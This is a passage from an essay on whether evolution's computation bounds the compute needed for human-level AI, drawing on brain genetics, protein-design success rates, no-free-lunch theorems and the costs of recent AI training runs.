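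Strong selection quickly switched on a gene that the bacteria already had, but it didn't produce a replacement for a missing one in the time available. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues deleted the gene, *citT*, no citrate users appeared in any flask. Citrate use is also unusually easy to reward, since the experimenter only has to withhold other food. A good test of general intelligence would be much harder to devise.

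### Genes that enlarged the human brain

Geneticists have found several genes that may have helped the human brain to grow. The best studied is *ARHGAP11B*, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a copying error duplicated part of an older gene about five million years ago, and a later change to a single letter gave the copy's protein a new ending. *The Gliocentric Brain* reports that the gene gained its effect on brain growth only with this second change. This resembles the pattern in which the first of two mutations brings no benefit, although the duplicate might have been useful in some other way.

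*ARHGAP11B* acts on basal progenitors, the fetal cells whose divisions produce most of the neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors. Blocking its function in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gene made ferret brains produce neurons for longer and increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex.

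These experiments are good evidence that the gene makes the neocortex larger, but much weaker evidence that it makes anyone more intelligent, because tissue in a dish can't show that. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct kinds of human, also had the gene, so it can't explain any difference between their minds and ours.

*TKTL1* is a candidate for such a difference. In nearly all living people, the protein this gene makes differs from the Neanderthal version by one building block. Pinson and colleagues proposed, based on laboratory experiments, that this change was a major cause of the differences between modern human and Neanderthal brains. Critics pointed out that some living people carry the older version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* found 62 carriers in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The older version seemed to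 have little effect on the shape of their frontal lobes or on their overall cognition. Only 17 of them lacked the modern version altogether. The gene is on the X chromosome, and the other 45 were women with one copy of each version. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a small effect, but a change that was decisive for human intelligence should have been easier to detect.

Even if the rare event was a mutation like the one in *ARHGAP11B*, and most planets never get one, that rarity would hardly be an obstacle for an AI designer. The mutation's known effects are a longer period of growth and more neurons. The nearest equivalents in an artificial neural network are the number of units in each layer and the number of layers, which designers choose before training and routinely vary. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is less than two doublings.

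Designers who didn't know how large a network was needed could build one of some starting size and keep doubling, reaching 1,024 times that size with the eleventh network. If the computation for each network is proportional to its size, all eleven together would take less than twice as much as the largest alone. The compute multiplier for this kind of luck is therefore below 2, however long evolution had to wait for the mutation.

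This reasoning could fail if *ARHGAP11B* mattered for a reason other than brain size. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so a large brain is not enough for human-level intelligence. Perhaps the extra neurons mattered because of where they grew and what they connected to. A designer might then have no single number to change, and might need a long search to find the right arrangement.

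This mutation also probably wasn't the only way to get a larger neocortex. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* mentions several other genes and mutations, found only in humans or their close relatives, that researchers have linked to brain size and shape. If any one of many mutations would have worked, getting one of them didn't take much luck.

### When a rare mutation would be hard for engineers too

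An engineer saves little if the change works only on a background that was itself rare. Leon and colleagues found that an active *citT* harmed 11 strains, and an engineer who tested the right change in one of those strains would have rejected it. The effect of *ARHGAP11B* also depends on the animal. In mice it mainly increased a type of progenitor that divides few times, while in ferrets it increased the type that researchers think matters most for a large neocortex. Someone who tested it only in mice might have underestimated its effect.

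The number of tests needed then depends on whether the engineer can recognise a suitable background before making the change. Suppose one background in a million is suitable, and the right change is one of 4.5 million pairs. If a suitable background is recognisable, finding it and then the change takes at most about 5.5 million tests. If it is not, the engineer may have to try every pair on every background, which is 4.5 × 10^12 tests. The bacterial experiment gives some reason to expect that suitable backgrounds will be hard to recognise. Blount and colleagues write that the preparatory mutations had no known effect they could screen for, so they could identify a promising clone only by letting it evolve.

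The saving also shrinks if the benefit is hard to measure when it first appears. Leon and colleagues could barely detect an advantage of 1%, even in tests designed to look for it. Natural selection can act on such a small advantage because its effect accumulates over many generations. An engineer who compares candidates in noisy trials has to repeat the trials, and needs four times as many to detect an effect half as large.

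If an improvement has no effect until several changes are in place, repeating trials doesn't help, and the engineer has to test combinations. The table extends the example of the 1,000-letter gene. The last column assumes that each test requires raising a human-sized brain for twenty years.

| Changes needed before anything improves | Possible combinations | FLOP to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2 × 10^27 |
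| 2 | 4.5 million | 3 × 10^30 |
| 3 | 4.5 billion | 3 × 10^33 |
| 4 | 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^36 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^39 |
| 6 | 1 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^41 |

With five changes, the search would still amount to about a hundredth of the anchor, but with six it would be six times the anchor. An engineer who knew less about where to look would exceed the anchor with fewer changes. If the gene could be any of a thousand, even five changes would be too many. At that point, the difficulty is that hardly any combinations work and no series of small improvements leads to one that does, rather than that a particular accident seldom happens.

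## What if workable designs for intelligence are scarce?

Engineers can choose an environment and make any change they like, but they can't increase the number of designs that work. If very few architectures or algorithms yield general intelligence, and no gradual path of improvement leads to them, engineers face the same obstacle as evolution. This scarce-designs hypothesis is the strongest case for a large compute multiplier.

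Scarcity alone doesn't make a design hard to find. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange living tissue would make an eye, yet eyes have evolved in many lineages. A slightly better eye is usually useful, so natural selection can reach a good one by small steps. Shulman and Bostrom write that the difficulty of finding an algorithm for intelligence depends on unknown facts, such as the effectiveness of hill-climbing, which means repeatedly moving to a nearby design that performs better.

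### How q falls with p

Suppose a fraction f of all possible designs work, and failed designs give no clue to where the others are. If evolution tests M designs before a planet becomes uninhabitable, its chance of success is about M × f, provided that this is small. Engineers who choose candidates no more wisely than evolution did will succeed in a fraction f of their trials. So:

p ≈ M × f

q = f ≈ p / M

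expected cost = c / q ≈ c × M / p

If p is a thousand times smaller because designs are scarcer, q is a thousand times smaller too. If an engineer's trial also takes as much computation as evolution's average trial, c × M equals the total computation for one planet, 10^41 FLOP. The expected computation is then 10^41 / p FLOP, which is the naive correction. That correction is right in this case, though it is usually far too large. Copying successes between simulated planets doesn't reduce the computation needed, because there are no partial successes to copy.

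Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature counts as one test, the lower figure gives 10^30 tests. If p is 10^-20, only one design in 10^50 works. Evolution's average test took 10^11 FLOP, so engineers would need 10^61 FLOP.

Engineers could still search more efficiently than evolution did. Most animals are near copies of their parents, so evolution tested far fewer than 10^30 different designs. If only one creature in a million was a new design, engineers who never tested the same design twice would need only a millionth as many trials. Quicker tests would also help. But these savings don't grow as p shrinks, so if p is small enough, the search would still take too long.

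### Why more computation might not help

Suppose a design depends on 66 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the roughly 7 × 10^19 combinations works. If each choice has a measurable effect of its own, engineers can settle them one at a time. If nothing improves until all 66 are right, they may have to try every combination. The table includes some cases in between, in which performance improves each time a whole group of choices is right.

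| Choices that must be right before anything improves | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 132 |
| 11 | 12,288 |
| 22 | 1.3 × 10^7 |
| 33 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 66 | 7.4 × 10^19 |

Every row has the same number of possible designs, so the scarcity of workable designs doesn't by itself determine how much computation is needed to find one. Extra computation also helps much less in the last row. With groups of 11, ten times as much computation is enough for a design with ten times as many choices. With no partial signal, it is enough for only about three more choices, and a million times as much is enough for only 20 more.

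If partly correct designs work no better than wrong ones, engineers also can't tell when they are close to success. Whether they have tried 1% of the combinations or 90%, every candidate so far has failed. A forecaster would have no measurable progress to extrapolate from.

### Where a scarce design could be hidden

Animals have many degrees of intelligence, from worms to apes, which looks like a gradual path. Workable designs could still be scarce if the path depends on a very improbable starting point, or if most paths stop short of human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe three ways this could happen.

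One possibility is that early neurons had a design that is hard to find and that today's models of neurons omit. But engineers wouldn't have to find it by blind search, because they can examine living neurons. Shulman notes that animal nervous systems are relatively easy to study and dissect.

Engineers could also simulate neurons in more detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, compared with 1,000 for the simplest models, according to Shulman and Bostrom. Models that divide the cell into many compartments need another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation. Simulating a brain of 10^11 neurons for twenty years at the highest level of detail would take about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, far below the anchor.

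The computation needed to simulate neurons in detail doesn't depend on how improbable neurons were, but it would matter more to someone who wanted to rerun evolution. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so simulating it with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 36,000 times as much computation as Cotra allowed, and would raise the evolution anchor to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. The extra detail also wouldn't help if nobody had identified the important process, since no model would include it.

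The rare design could instead be an obscure feature of the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different anatomy, but all of them use opsin proteins and some regulatory genes, such as *PAX6*, inherited from their common ancestor. Every later intelligent animal might likewise have depended on a genetic or physiological mechanism that took extraordinary luck to evolve but had no visible effect at the time. Shulman's example is a neural architecture that keeps working as brains grow.

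Engineers would find this feature hard to identify. Earthworms and nematodes descend from the same ancestor and may also have the feature, so comparing intelligent descendants with simple ones might not reveal it. Biologists would have to look at animals that branched off earlier, such as jellyfish, which differ in many ways unrelated to intelligence. Until a design happened to include the feature, q would stay near zero however well the engineers handled everything else.

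But if engineers could list a thousand candidate features and test each separately, they would need at most a thousand tests to find the right one, even if it evolved on only one planet in 10^20.

The third possibility is the blocked niche, in which the first kind of nervous system to arise works well and keeps out better kinds, but cannot be extended to human level. This leaves no evidence in the timing of evolution, but only if nervous systems arise quickly. If they arise rarely and one kind in a thousand is extendable, evolving an extendable one is a hard step, a thousand times harder than evolving any nervous system at all, and the usual conclusions about timing hold.

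Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers could conceivably meet similar dead ends, although people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach. For example, a method might improve quickly, attract nearly all the money and researchers, and then stop improving before it reaches human level.

If workable designs are scarce, partial success could be misleading, which may be worse than having no signal. Suppose the designs that can be extended perform poorly when small. Engineers who test small versions and discard the worst 90% would then throw away the designs they need. Graded tests help a lot if evolution merely lacked a goal, but here they would steer the search toward designs that can't be extended.

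Octopuses and crows narrow these possibilities. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human existence doesn't require either animal to be clever, so the observation selection effect can't explain why both are. If getting from the wormlike ancestor to these abilities took extraordinary luck, it probably wouldn't have happened in several lineages. Shulman infers that no hard step much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, was needed to reach this level. But we can't learn from these animals how much luck was needed before the lineages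 separated, whether for the origin of neurons or for some hidden feature of the ancestor, or how much was needed to get from a crow's abilities to a human's. They also don't rule out dead ends, since the brain of an octopus or a crow may be one.

### How scarce are working proteins?

Nobody can measure what fraction of algorithms are intelligent, but biochemists have measured how often random proteins work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 80 has about 10^104 possible sequences. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Keefe and Szostak made 6 × 10^12 random chains of this length and looked for any that bind ATP, a small molecule that supplies cells with energy. They found four, which appear unrelated to any natural protein.

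Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, describes how Keefe and Szostak passed the library over a column that carried ATP, copied the proteins that stuck, and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound the column. They estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 binds ATP. Four in 6 × 10^12 would be nearer one in 10^12, so the estimate presumably allows for proteins that the procedure lost. Brem adds that the attached RNA seems to have helped the early proteins bind, in which case ATP-binding proteins may be scarcer than the estimate implies.

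Working proteins are scarcer for some functions than for others. *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* describes a search of about 10^8 random sequences, each coding for about 50 amino acids, which found proteins that protect bacteria from a virus. There are also so many possible chains of 80 amino acids that, if the estimate of one in 10^11 is right, about 10^93 of them bind ATP.

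Protein designers now need far fewer attempts than this scarcity would suggest. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, earlier methods based on physical energy calculations generally succeeded less than 1% or less than 0.01% of the time, depending on the target. Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas report laboratory success rates of 10–100% in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (2025). ByteDance reports success rates of 70–80% on two targets for its tool, *SeedProteo* (2025).

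Those designs bind other proteins. Proteins that bind small molecules such as ATP are a closer comparison, and they have been harder to design. Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *BoltzGen*, computed 10,000 designs for binding the cancer drug rucaparib and made six, of which five worked. For a dye related to rhodamine, they computed 20,000 and made four, all of which worked.

| Search | Target | Share of tested candidates that bound |
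|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, Keefe and Szostak | ATP | About 1 in 10^11 |
| Earlier physics-based design | Other proteins | Below 1% or 0.01% |
| Pacesa and colleagues | Other proteins | 10–100% |
| *SeedProteo* | Two proteins | 70–80% |
| Stark and colleagues | Two small molecules | 9 of 10 |

The last row overstates the designers' success rate, because a computer had already rejected nearly all the candidates. Even if none of the untested designs would have worked, nine of the 30,000 computed designs succeeded, which is still about 30 million times better than one in 10^11. The designed proteins also bind weakly. As measured by how readily the molecules separate, they bind their targets 300 to 2,500 times less tightly than the best of Keefe and Szostak's proteins binds ATP. But that protein came from further rounds of mutation and selection, which suggests that small improvements are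 available once a protein works at all.

More recent designs bind small molecules more tightly. *Rapid assessment of chemical complementarity of ligands for protein design* reports micromolar binding or better after testing fewer than ten designs, and *Small-molecule binding and sensing with a designed protein family* reports nanomolar to low micromolar binding for six molecules. A nanomolar binder binds its target about a thousand times more tightly than a micromolar one. In *Zero-shot design of drug-binding proteins via neural iterative selection−expansion*, Fry, Slaw and Polizzi (2026) use two neural networks in turn, one to propose sequences and the other to predict the structure of the protein with its target.

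So an informed designer can need fewer than ten laboratory tests to solve a problem that only one random candidate in 100 billion solves. But the deep-learning tools were trained on proteins that evolution had already produced, and designers of minds may not have a similar advantage.

Protein design is still unreliable for harder tasks. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* notes that success rates are inconsistent and tend to be lower when designers try to build in a function. *SeedProteo* reports that in computer checks of simple helical proteins, an older tool, RFDiffusion, succeeded 87% of the time with 100 amino acids and 73% with 200, but had too few successes to score with 300 or more.

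A design can also pass a test without working as intended. Stark and colleagues tested 1,808 short chains designed to disable a bacterial protein. Of these, 19.5% slowed the growth of *E. coli* more than fourfold, but only 3% lost this effect when the researchers altered the part meant to touch the target. Many of the other chains that slowed growth may have harmed the bacteria in some other way.

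Intelligence may be much scarcer than ATP binding, but a frequency of one in 10^11 would not be low enough to invalidate the anchor. If each of 10^11 trials required raising a human-sized brain for twenty years, the total would be 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Keefe and Szostak could search blindly because each trial used a single molecule and they could run trillions at once.

### What do the no-free-lunch theorems imply?

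The designers did better than random search because they knew about proteins. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in their best-known form in 1997, explain why some such knowledge is necessary. They show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

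For example, suppose there are four designs, each of which either works or fails. That makes 16 possible patterns. If all 16 are equally likely and the first design fails, eight patterns remain, and the second design works in four of them, so its chance of working is still one half. Test results therefore give the searcher no information about untested designs, and no order of testing is better than another.

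A faster computer makes each trial quicker but doesn't reduce the number of trials. An engineer who beats blind search must therefore know something about the problem, or use a method that happens to suit it. For example, an earlier version of Stark and colleagues' software had a flaw that made its ranking of designs almost random, and none of the designs they tested from it worked. In similar experiments with the corrected version, eight of 14 designs showed signs of binding.

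The theorems are consistent with engineers doing better than evolution. They average over all possible problems, and in almost all of those, similar designs perform no more alike than unrelated ones. Natural selection would fail at such problems too. Baum argued that evolution can't have relied on brute force, and the numbers support him. Even 10^40 creatures could try every possible DNA sequence only up to a length of about 66 letters, whereas the human genome has about three billion. Evolution must have exploited some regularity in how designs perform, and engineers might exploit the same one or a different one.

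Knowledge can even make it easy for engineers to do things that evolution hardly ever achieves. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. The time an animal would need to evolve a nuclear reactor would not have been a useful guide to how hard it was for physicists to build one. But the physicists had a theory they could use to work out which arrangements of matter to try, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

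### How much knowledge would cancel the luck?

We can express both luck and knowledge in bits. An event with probability p has an improbability of log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of p adds one bit. A probability of 10^-20 is about 66 bits, the same as flipping 66 heads in a row or guessing 14 random letters of the alphabet correctly.

A fact is worth one bit if it lets engineers discard half of the remaining candidates without discarding any workable ones. It then doubles q. If designs are scarce and engineers otherwise search like evolution, K bits of knowledge reduce the multiplier from 1/p to:

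compute multiplier = 1 / (p × 2^K)

| p | Improbability in bits | Multiplier with 50 bits of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 20 | Below 1 |
| 10^-11 | 37 | Below 1 |
| 10^-20 | 66 | About 10^5 |
| 10^-1000 | 3,322 | About 10^985 |

With 66 bits of information, the expected compute for a p of 10^-20 returns to 10^41 FLOP. Those bits offset the luck evolution needed, but they don't identify the design. If evolution tested 10^30 designs on each planet, the engineers would still face a search of that size, equivalent to another 100 bits. The anchor already includes the compute for that search.

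The protein results show roughly how much knowledge a design tool can supply. One success in 10^11 is 37 bits, and nine in 30,000 is about 12. The difference suggests that the program that generated the designs supplied at least 25 bits, though this is a rough estimate because the targets and the strength of binding differ. Choosing which designs to make supplied up to 12 more.

Sixty-six bits is less information than a short sentence contains, but it has to be correct and not redundant. Two facts that rule out the same candidates count only once, and a false belief can rule out every workable design. Suppose engineers rely on 66 independent yes-or-no answers, each worth one bit. They have a 52% chance of getting them all right if each answer is 99% reliable, but only about a 0.1% chance if each is 90% reliable.

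When partial success gives no signal, engineers can't learn these answers from failed trials and would have to get them from theory or from a design that already works. The selection effect that hides evolution's failures also ensures that every evolved civilisation has such a design in its own brains. Even under Hard Intelligence, where intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000, making up for that luck would take 3,322 bits of information, or about 415 bytes. The human genome holds about six billion bits. These may well include the information needed, but engineers would have to work out which bits matter for intelligence.

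## What has machine learning shown about the cost of directed search?

Machine learning is the best available example of a directed search for intelligence. So far, engineers have used a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP. But their systems learned from text written by people, whose minds had already evolved, and how far this undermines the comparison with evolution is debatable.

### How far below the anchor is current training?

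One of the largest training runs so far produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts the run at almost 10^27 FLOP. The figure is an estimate because the big AI companies don't publish the details of their training.

The hardware makes the estimate plausible. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 1.979 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, 100,000 chips would perform 1.5 to 2 × 10^27 operations in that time. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's top speed, but newer chips are faster than the H100.

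The table compares this run with others and with the anchor. The two rows for a year of computing are calculated from Epoch AI's chip counts, on the unrealistic assumption that every chip runs at top speed all year.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-1 (2018) | 2 × 10^19 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Almost 10^27 |
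| One year on all the chips used by five leading AI developers at the end of 2025 | 4 × 10^29 |
| One year on all AI chips operating at the end of 2025 | 10^30 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 |

Astra's training used 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor. The worms in Cotra's calculation perform as much in about 100 seconds. In 2022, Epoch AI noted that Google's PaLM model had used 17 orders of magnitude less than the anchor.

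The five developers in the table are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that together they used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s is operating worldwide. All of that hardware would take 100 billion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

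Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world's AI chips could perform all the computation in the anchor in a single year by about 2047. But Epoch AI argues that the leading developers may keep adding chips quickly for only the next few years unless the economy is transformed, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

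The gap is smaller after adjusting for progress in algorithms, because Cotra's anchors are measured in FLOP spent with the algorithms of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in her forecast to this progress. She expected the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it has tripled each year. Six years of tripling is a factor of about 700, so training something like Astra with 2020 algorithms would have taken roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still 11 orders of magnitude below the anchor. The factor is very rough, because measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

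### What did this computation buy?

According to Infobae, Astra can use web browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, and can produce complete documents and presentations. On hard tasks, one copy of the model proposes an approach and assigns others to try alternatives and check the results. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Astra first on an index that combines many tests of ability and reported a record score for it in mathematics. Astra was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

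People disagree about whether any of this is general intelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says artificial general intelligence has arrived, though his company sells the chips used to build AI systems. Scott Alexander, also writing in 2026, treats it as not yet invented in his retrospective on Cotra's forecast. He writes that AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were only just approaching those that take a day. His post doesn't discuss Astra. Neither man uses Cotra's test, which is whether a system changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

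The comparison with the anchor doesn't depend on who is right. Whatever Astra can do, engineers achieved it with far less computation than evolution used, and they didn't need a multiple of evolution's computation to allow for luck. If Astra lacks something that human-level intelligence requires, we can't infer from the computation used to train Astra how much the missing part will take.

### Counting the failed experiments

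The cost of the final training run understates the cost of the search because it leaves out failed attempts. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution might be too low for the same reason. For AI companies, though, the spending on failed attempts is recorded in their accounts.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what they spent on the final training runs of the models they released.

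| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models they never released. Including this spending multiplies the cost by 4 to 10. The multiplier for computation is probably a little smaller, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

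Counting only the final training run can give the wrong impression of which model was harder to develop. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total when experiments are included.

If research and training together took 10 times the compute of training alone, the total for Astra would be about 10^28 FLOP. That leaves out earlier models and other companies' discoveries, which OpenAI could learn from. A very generous estimate would count every calculation that any AI chip has ever performed, including work done for customers. Because capacity has more than tripled each year, that total is only a few times 10^30 FLOP through the end of 2026.

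The search also includes the researchers' own thinking. If a million people had worked on AI for 2,000 hours a year for ten years, and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second, their thinking would add about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which hardly changes the total. So the entire search to date, including failed attempts, has used at least ten orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor.

Part of the reason is that a trial can be much smaller than the final run. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. In 2024 it spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs. If it had spent all of that on trials that each cost a thousandth as much as the final runs, it could have run about 9,000 of them.

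Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. They are useful only if small models give some indication of how large ones will perform. If OpenAI could have told a good design from a bad one only by training a full-sized model, each trial would have cost as much as the final run, and the company could have afforded only nine trials.

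These figures are biased, however, because companies work on improvements they think they can find. An improvement that would take 10^11 trials doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, because nobody has found it, and perhaps nobody has looked. The record therefore shows that many useful steps had a fairly high q, the chance that one trial succeeds, but not that every necessary step has one.

### The objection from inherited text

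The main objection to this is that language models did not start from scratch. Much of their training consists of predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Modeling how mathematicians reason helps to predict the next line of a proof, and modeling what people believe and want helps to predict how an argument will continue. The network is therefore learning from the output of minds that evolution has already produced, much as protein design tools learned from natural proteins.

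If so, 10^27 FLOP is the compute needed to copy some of the results of a successful search. It doesn't measure the compute needed for the search itself, just as the time a student takes to learn calculus doesn't measure the time needed to invent it.

The observation selection effect strengthens the objection. Every civilisation that trains language models has text by intelligent beings to train them on, whether intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in 10^1000. We might expect language models to succeed in either case, so their success is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, or that engineers would have succeeded without such text.

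Epoch AI puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion. If each had a brain that ran at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, they performed a total of 10^35 FLOP. This total covers the thinking behind the text and all the thoughts nobody wrote down, and it is a millionth of the anchor. Adding the computation behind human culture to the engineers' own would therefore not bring the sum close to 10^41 FLOP. The main thing the engineers did not have to compute was the design of the brains that produced the culture. Evolution used the whole of the anchor to find that design, and possibly needed an enormous amount of luck as well.

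#### Does it matter that the text was free?

A forecaster perhaps doesn't need to count the computation evolution used to make the text possible. The anchor is supposed to limit the computation that actual engineers will need, and they already have the text, just as they already have their own brains. If the text raises q from one in 10^20 to one in a hundred, the forecaster should use one in a hundred.

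This reply is correct within its scope, so the objection defeats only one use of the evidence. Language models show that engineers in 2026 can obtain certain abilities with 10^27 FLOP, but they don't show that a blind search for intelligence would take little compute.

But the reply covers only abilities that engineers can get from the text, and the text may lack one that is necessary. People seldom describe what every reader can already do. They are more likely to write down the plan that worked than the ones they abandoned, and they rarely explain why they doubted the abandoned ones. A model might be able to reconstruct such abilities from the traces they leave in writing. If it can't, engineers would have to find them another way, and the text would not reduce the cost.

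Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a reason to think that text contains much of what matters. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation, but humans also pass on some of what they learn. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion per generation, and that culture retains one part in 10,000 of what they achieve. Culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He concludes that people became capable in so many areas because each generation improved the "training data" it left to the next, rather than because of a small change in the brain's architecture.

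The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, since it treats one adjustment to a brain as equivalent to one generation of natural selection. The broader argument is plausible, and if it is right, engineers with access to the written record already have the most important ingredient. But the brain still matters. Dogs grow up surrounded by human culture and never learn to read, so something in the human brain makes it possible to use that culture. The question is whether engineers' networks already have an adequate substitute.

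More text and computation do not always make a model much better. According to Transformer, Grok 4 learned from more data in its first stage of training than any other model at the time, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had found. If they are right, engineers could discover what Grok 4 lacked by experiment, and those at other companies already had.

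#### What a missing ability would cost

The table gives the expected computation for different values of q, assuming that one necessary ability is absent from the text and that each attempt to find it requires a training run as large as Astra's.

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | Expected computation (FLOP) | Years on all AI chips operating at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^30 | 1 |
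| 1 in a million | 10^33 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10^14 | 10^41 | 10^11 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^47 | 10^17 |

The anchor fails as an upper limit only if q is below one in 10^14. If a missing ability had a q of one in a million, the anchor would still hold, but engineers limited to these full-sized attempts would take a long time to produce that ability. So a stall in AI progress would not by itself show that evolution had been extraordinarily lucky. Steady progress does not rule out a very low q either, because an ability that nobody has needed yet could still have one.

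Progress has been fairly steady. Alexander notes that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used in training, have mostly held since Cotra's report. He sees only two breaks in the trends: training runs began growing faster in about 2010, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete began growing faster in about 2024. He connects the second with letting models compute for longer before they answer. Neither break looks like a search that makes no progress until it happens to find a rare design. The steady trend is evidence against scarce designs for the abilities that engineers have measured, since partial success should give no signal if designs are scarce.

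### Searches that inherit less

A search for learning methods would be more informative if the methods had no human text to copy. Some engineers have tried this by running one search inside another. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes many network designs, trains each one, and uses the results to decide which designs to try next. In *meta-learning*, an outer process adjusts how a network learns, and an inner process does the learning.

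Evolution had the same structure, with selection among genomes as the outer search and each animal's learning during its life as the inner one. Pope points out how wasteful this was. An animal's brain might make a billion adjustments, but everything it had learned disappeared when the animal died, and the outer search advanced by one small step. The evolution anchor counts all of that activity.

Engineers have found little reason to copy this. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner process as for the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner computation. Pope doubts that a difference of several orders of magnitude between the two would ever be efficient. He thinks the best known way to use a given amount of computation is to tune the method on small models and then train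 one large model, rather than divide the computation among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs.

This supports the claim that a directed search can avoid much of evolution's waste. It is weaker evidence about how much work it takes to find a learning method from nothing. The programs in these experiments started without essays or proofs to learn from, but people had given them the neural network and the procedure for training it, which were the product of decades of engineering.

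Pope also guessed in 2023 that OpenAI had used less computation to tune GPT-4's design and training than it used for the final run. Denain and Wu's figures for 2024 suggest that he underestimated how much computation experiments use, at least for later models. His mistake is small on the scale of the anchor, at one order of magnitude out of fourteen.

### Have engineers invented the same things repeatedly?

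Biologists treat repeated evolution as a sign that a trait is easy to reach. Similarly, if several research groups independently invented the same neural network component, it was presumably not very hard to find. Spiro (2026), an independent researcher, lists 14 such components in the preprint *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* and says that different groups invented each one three to five times.

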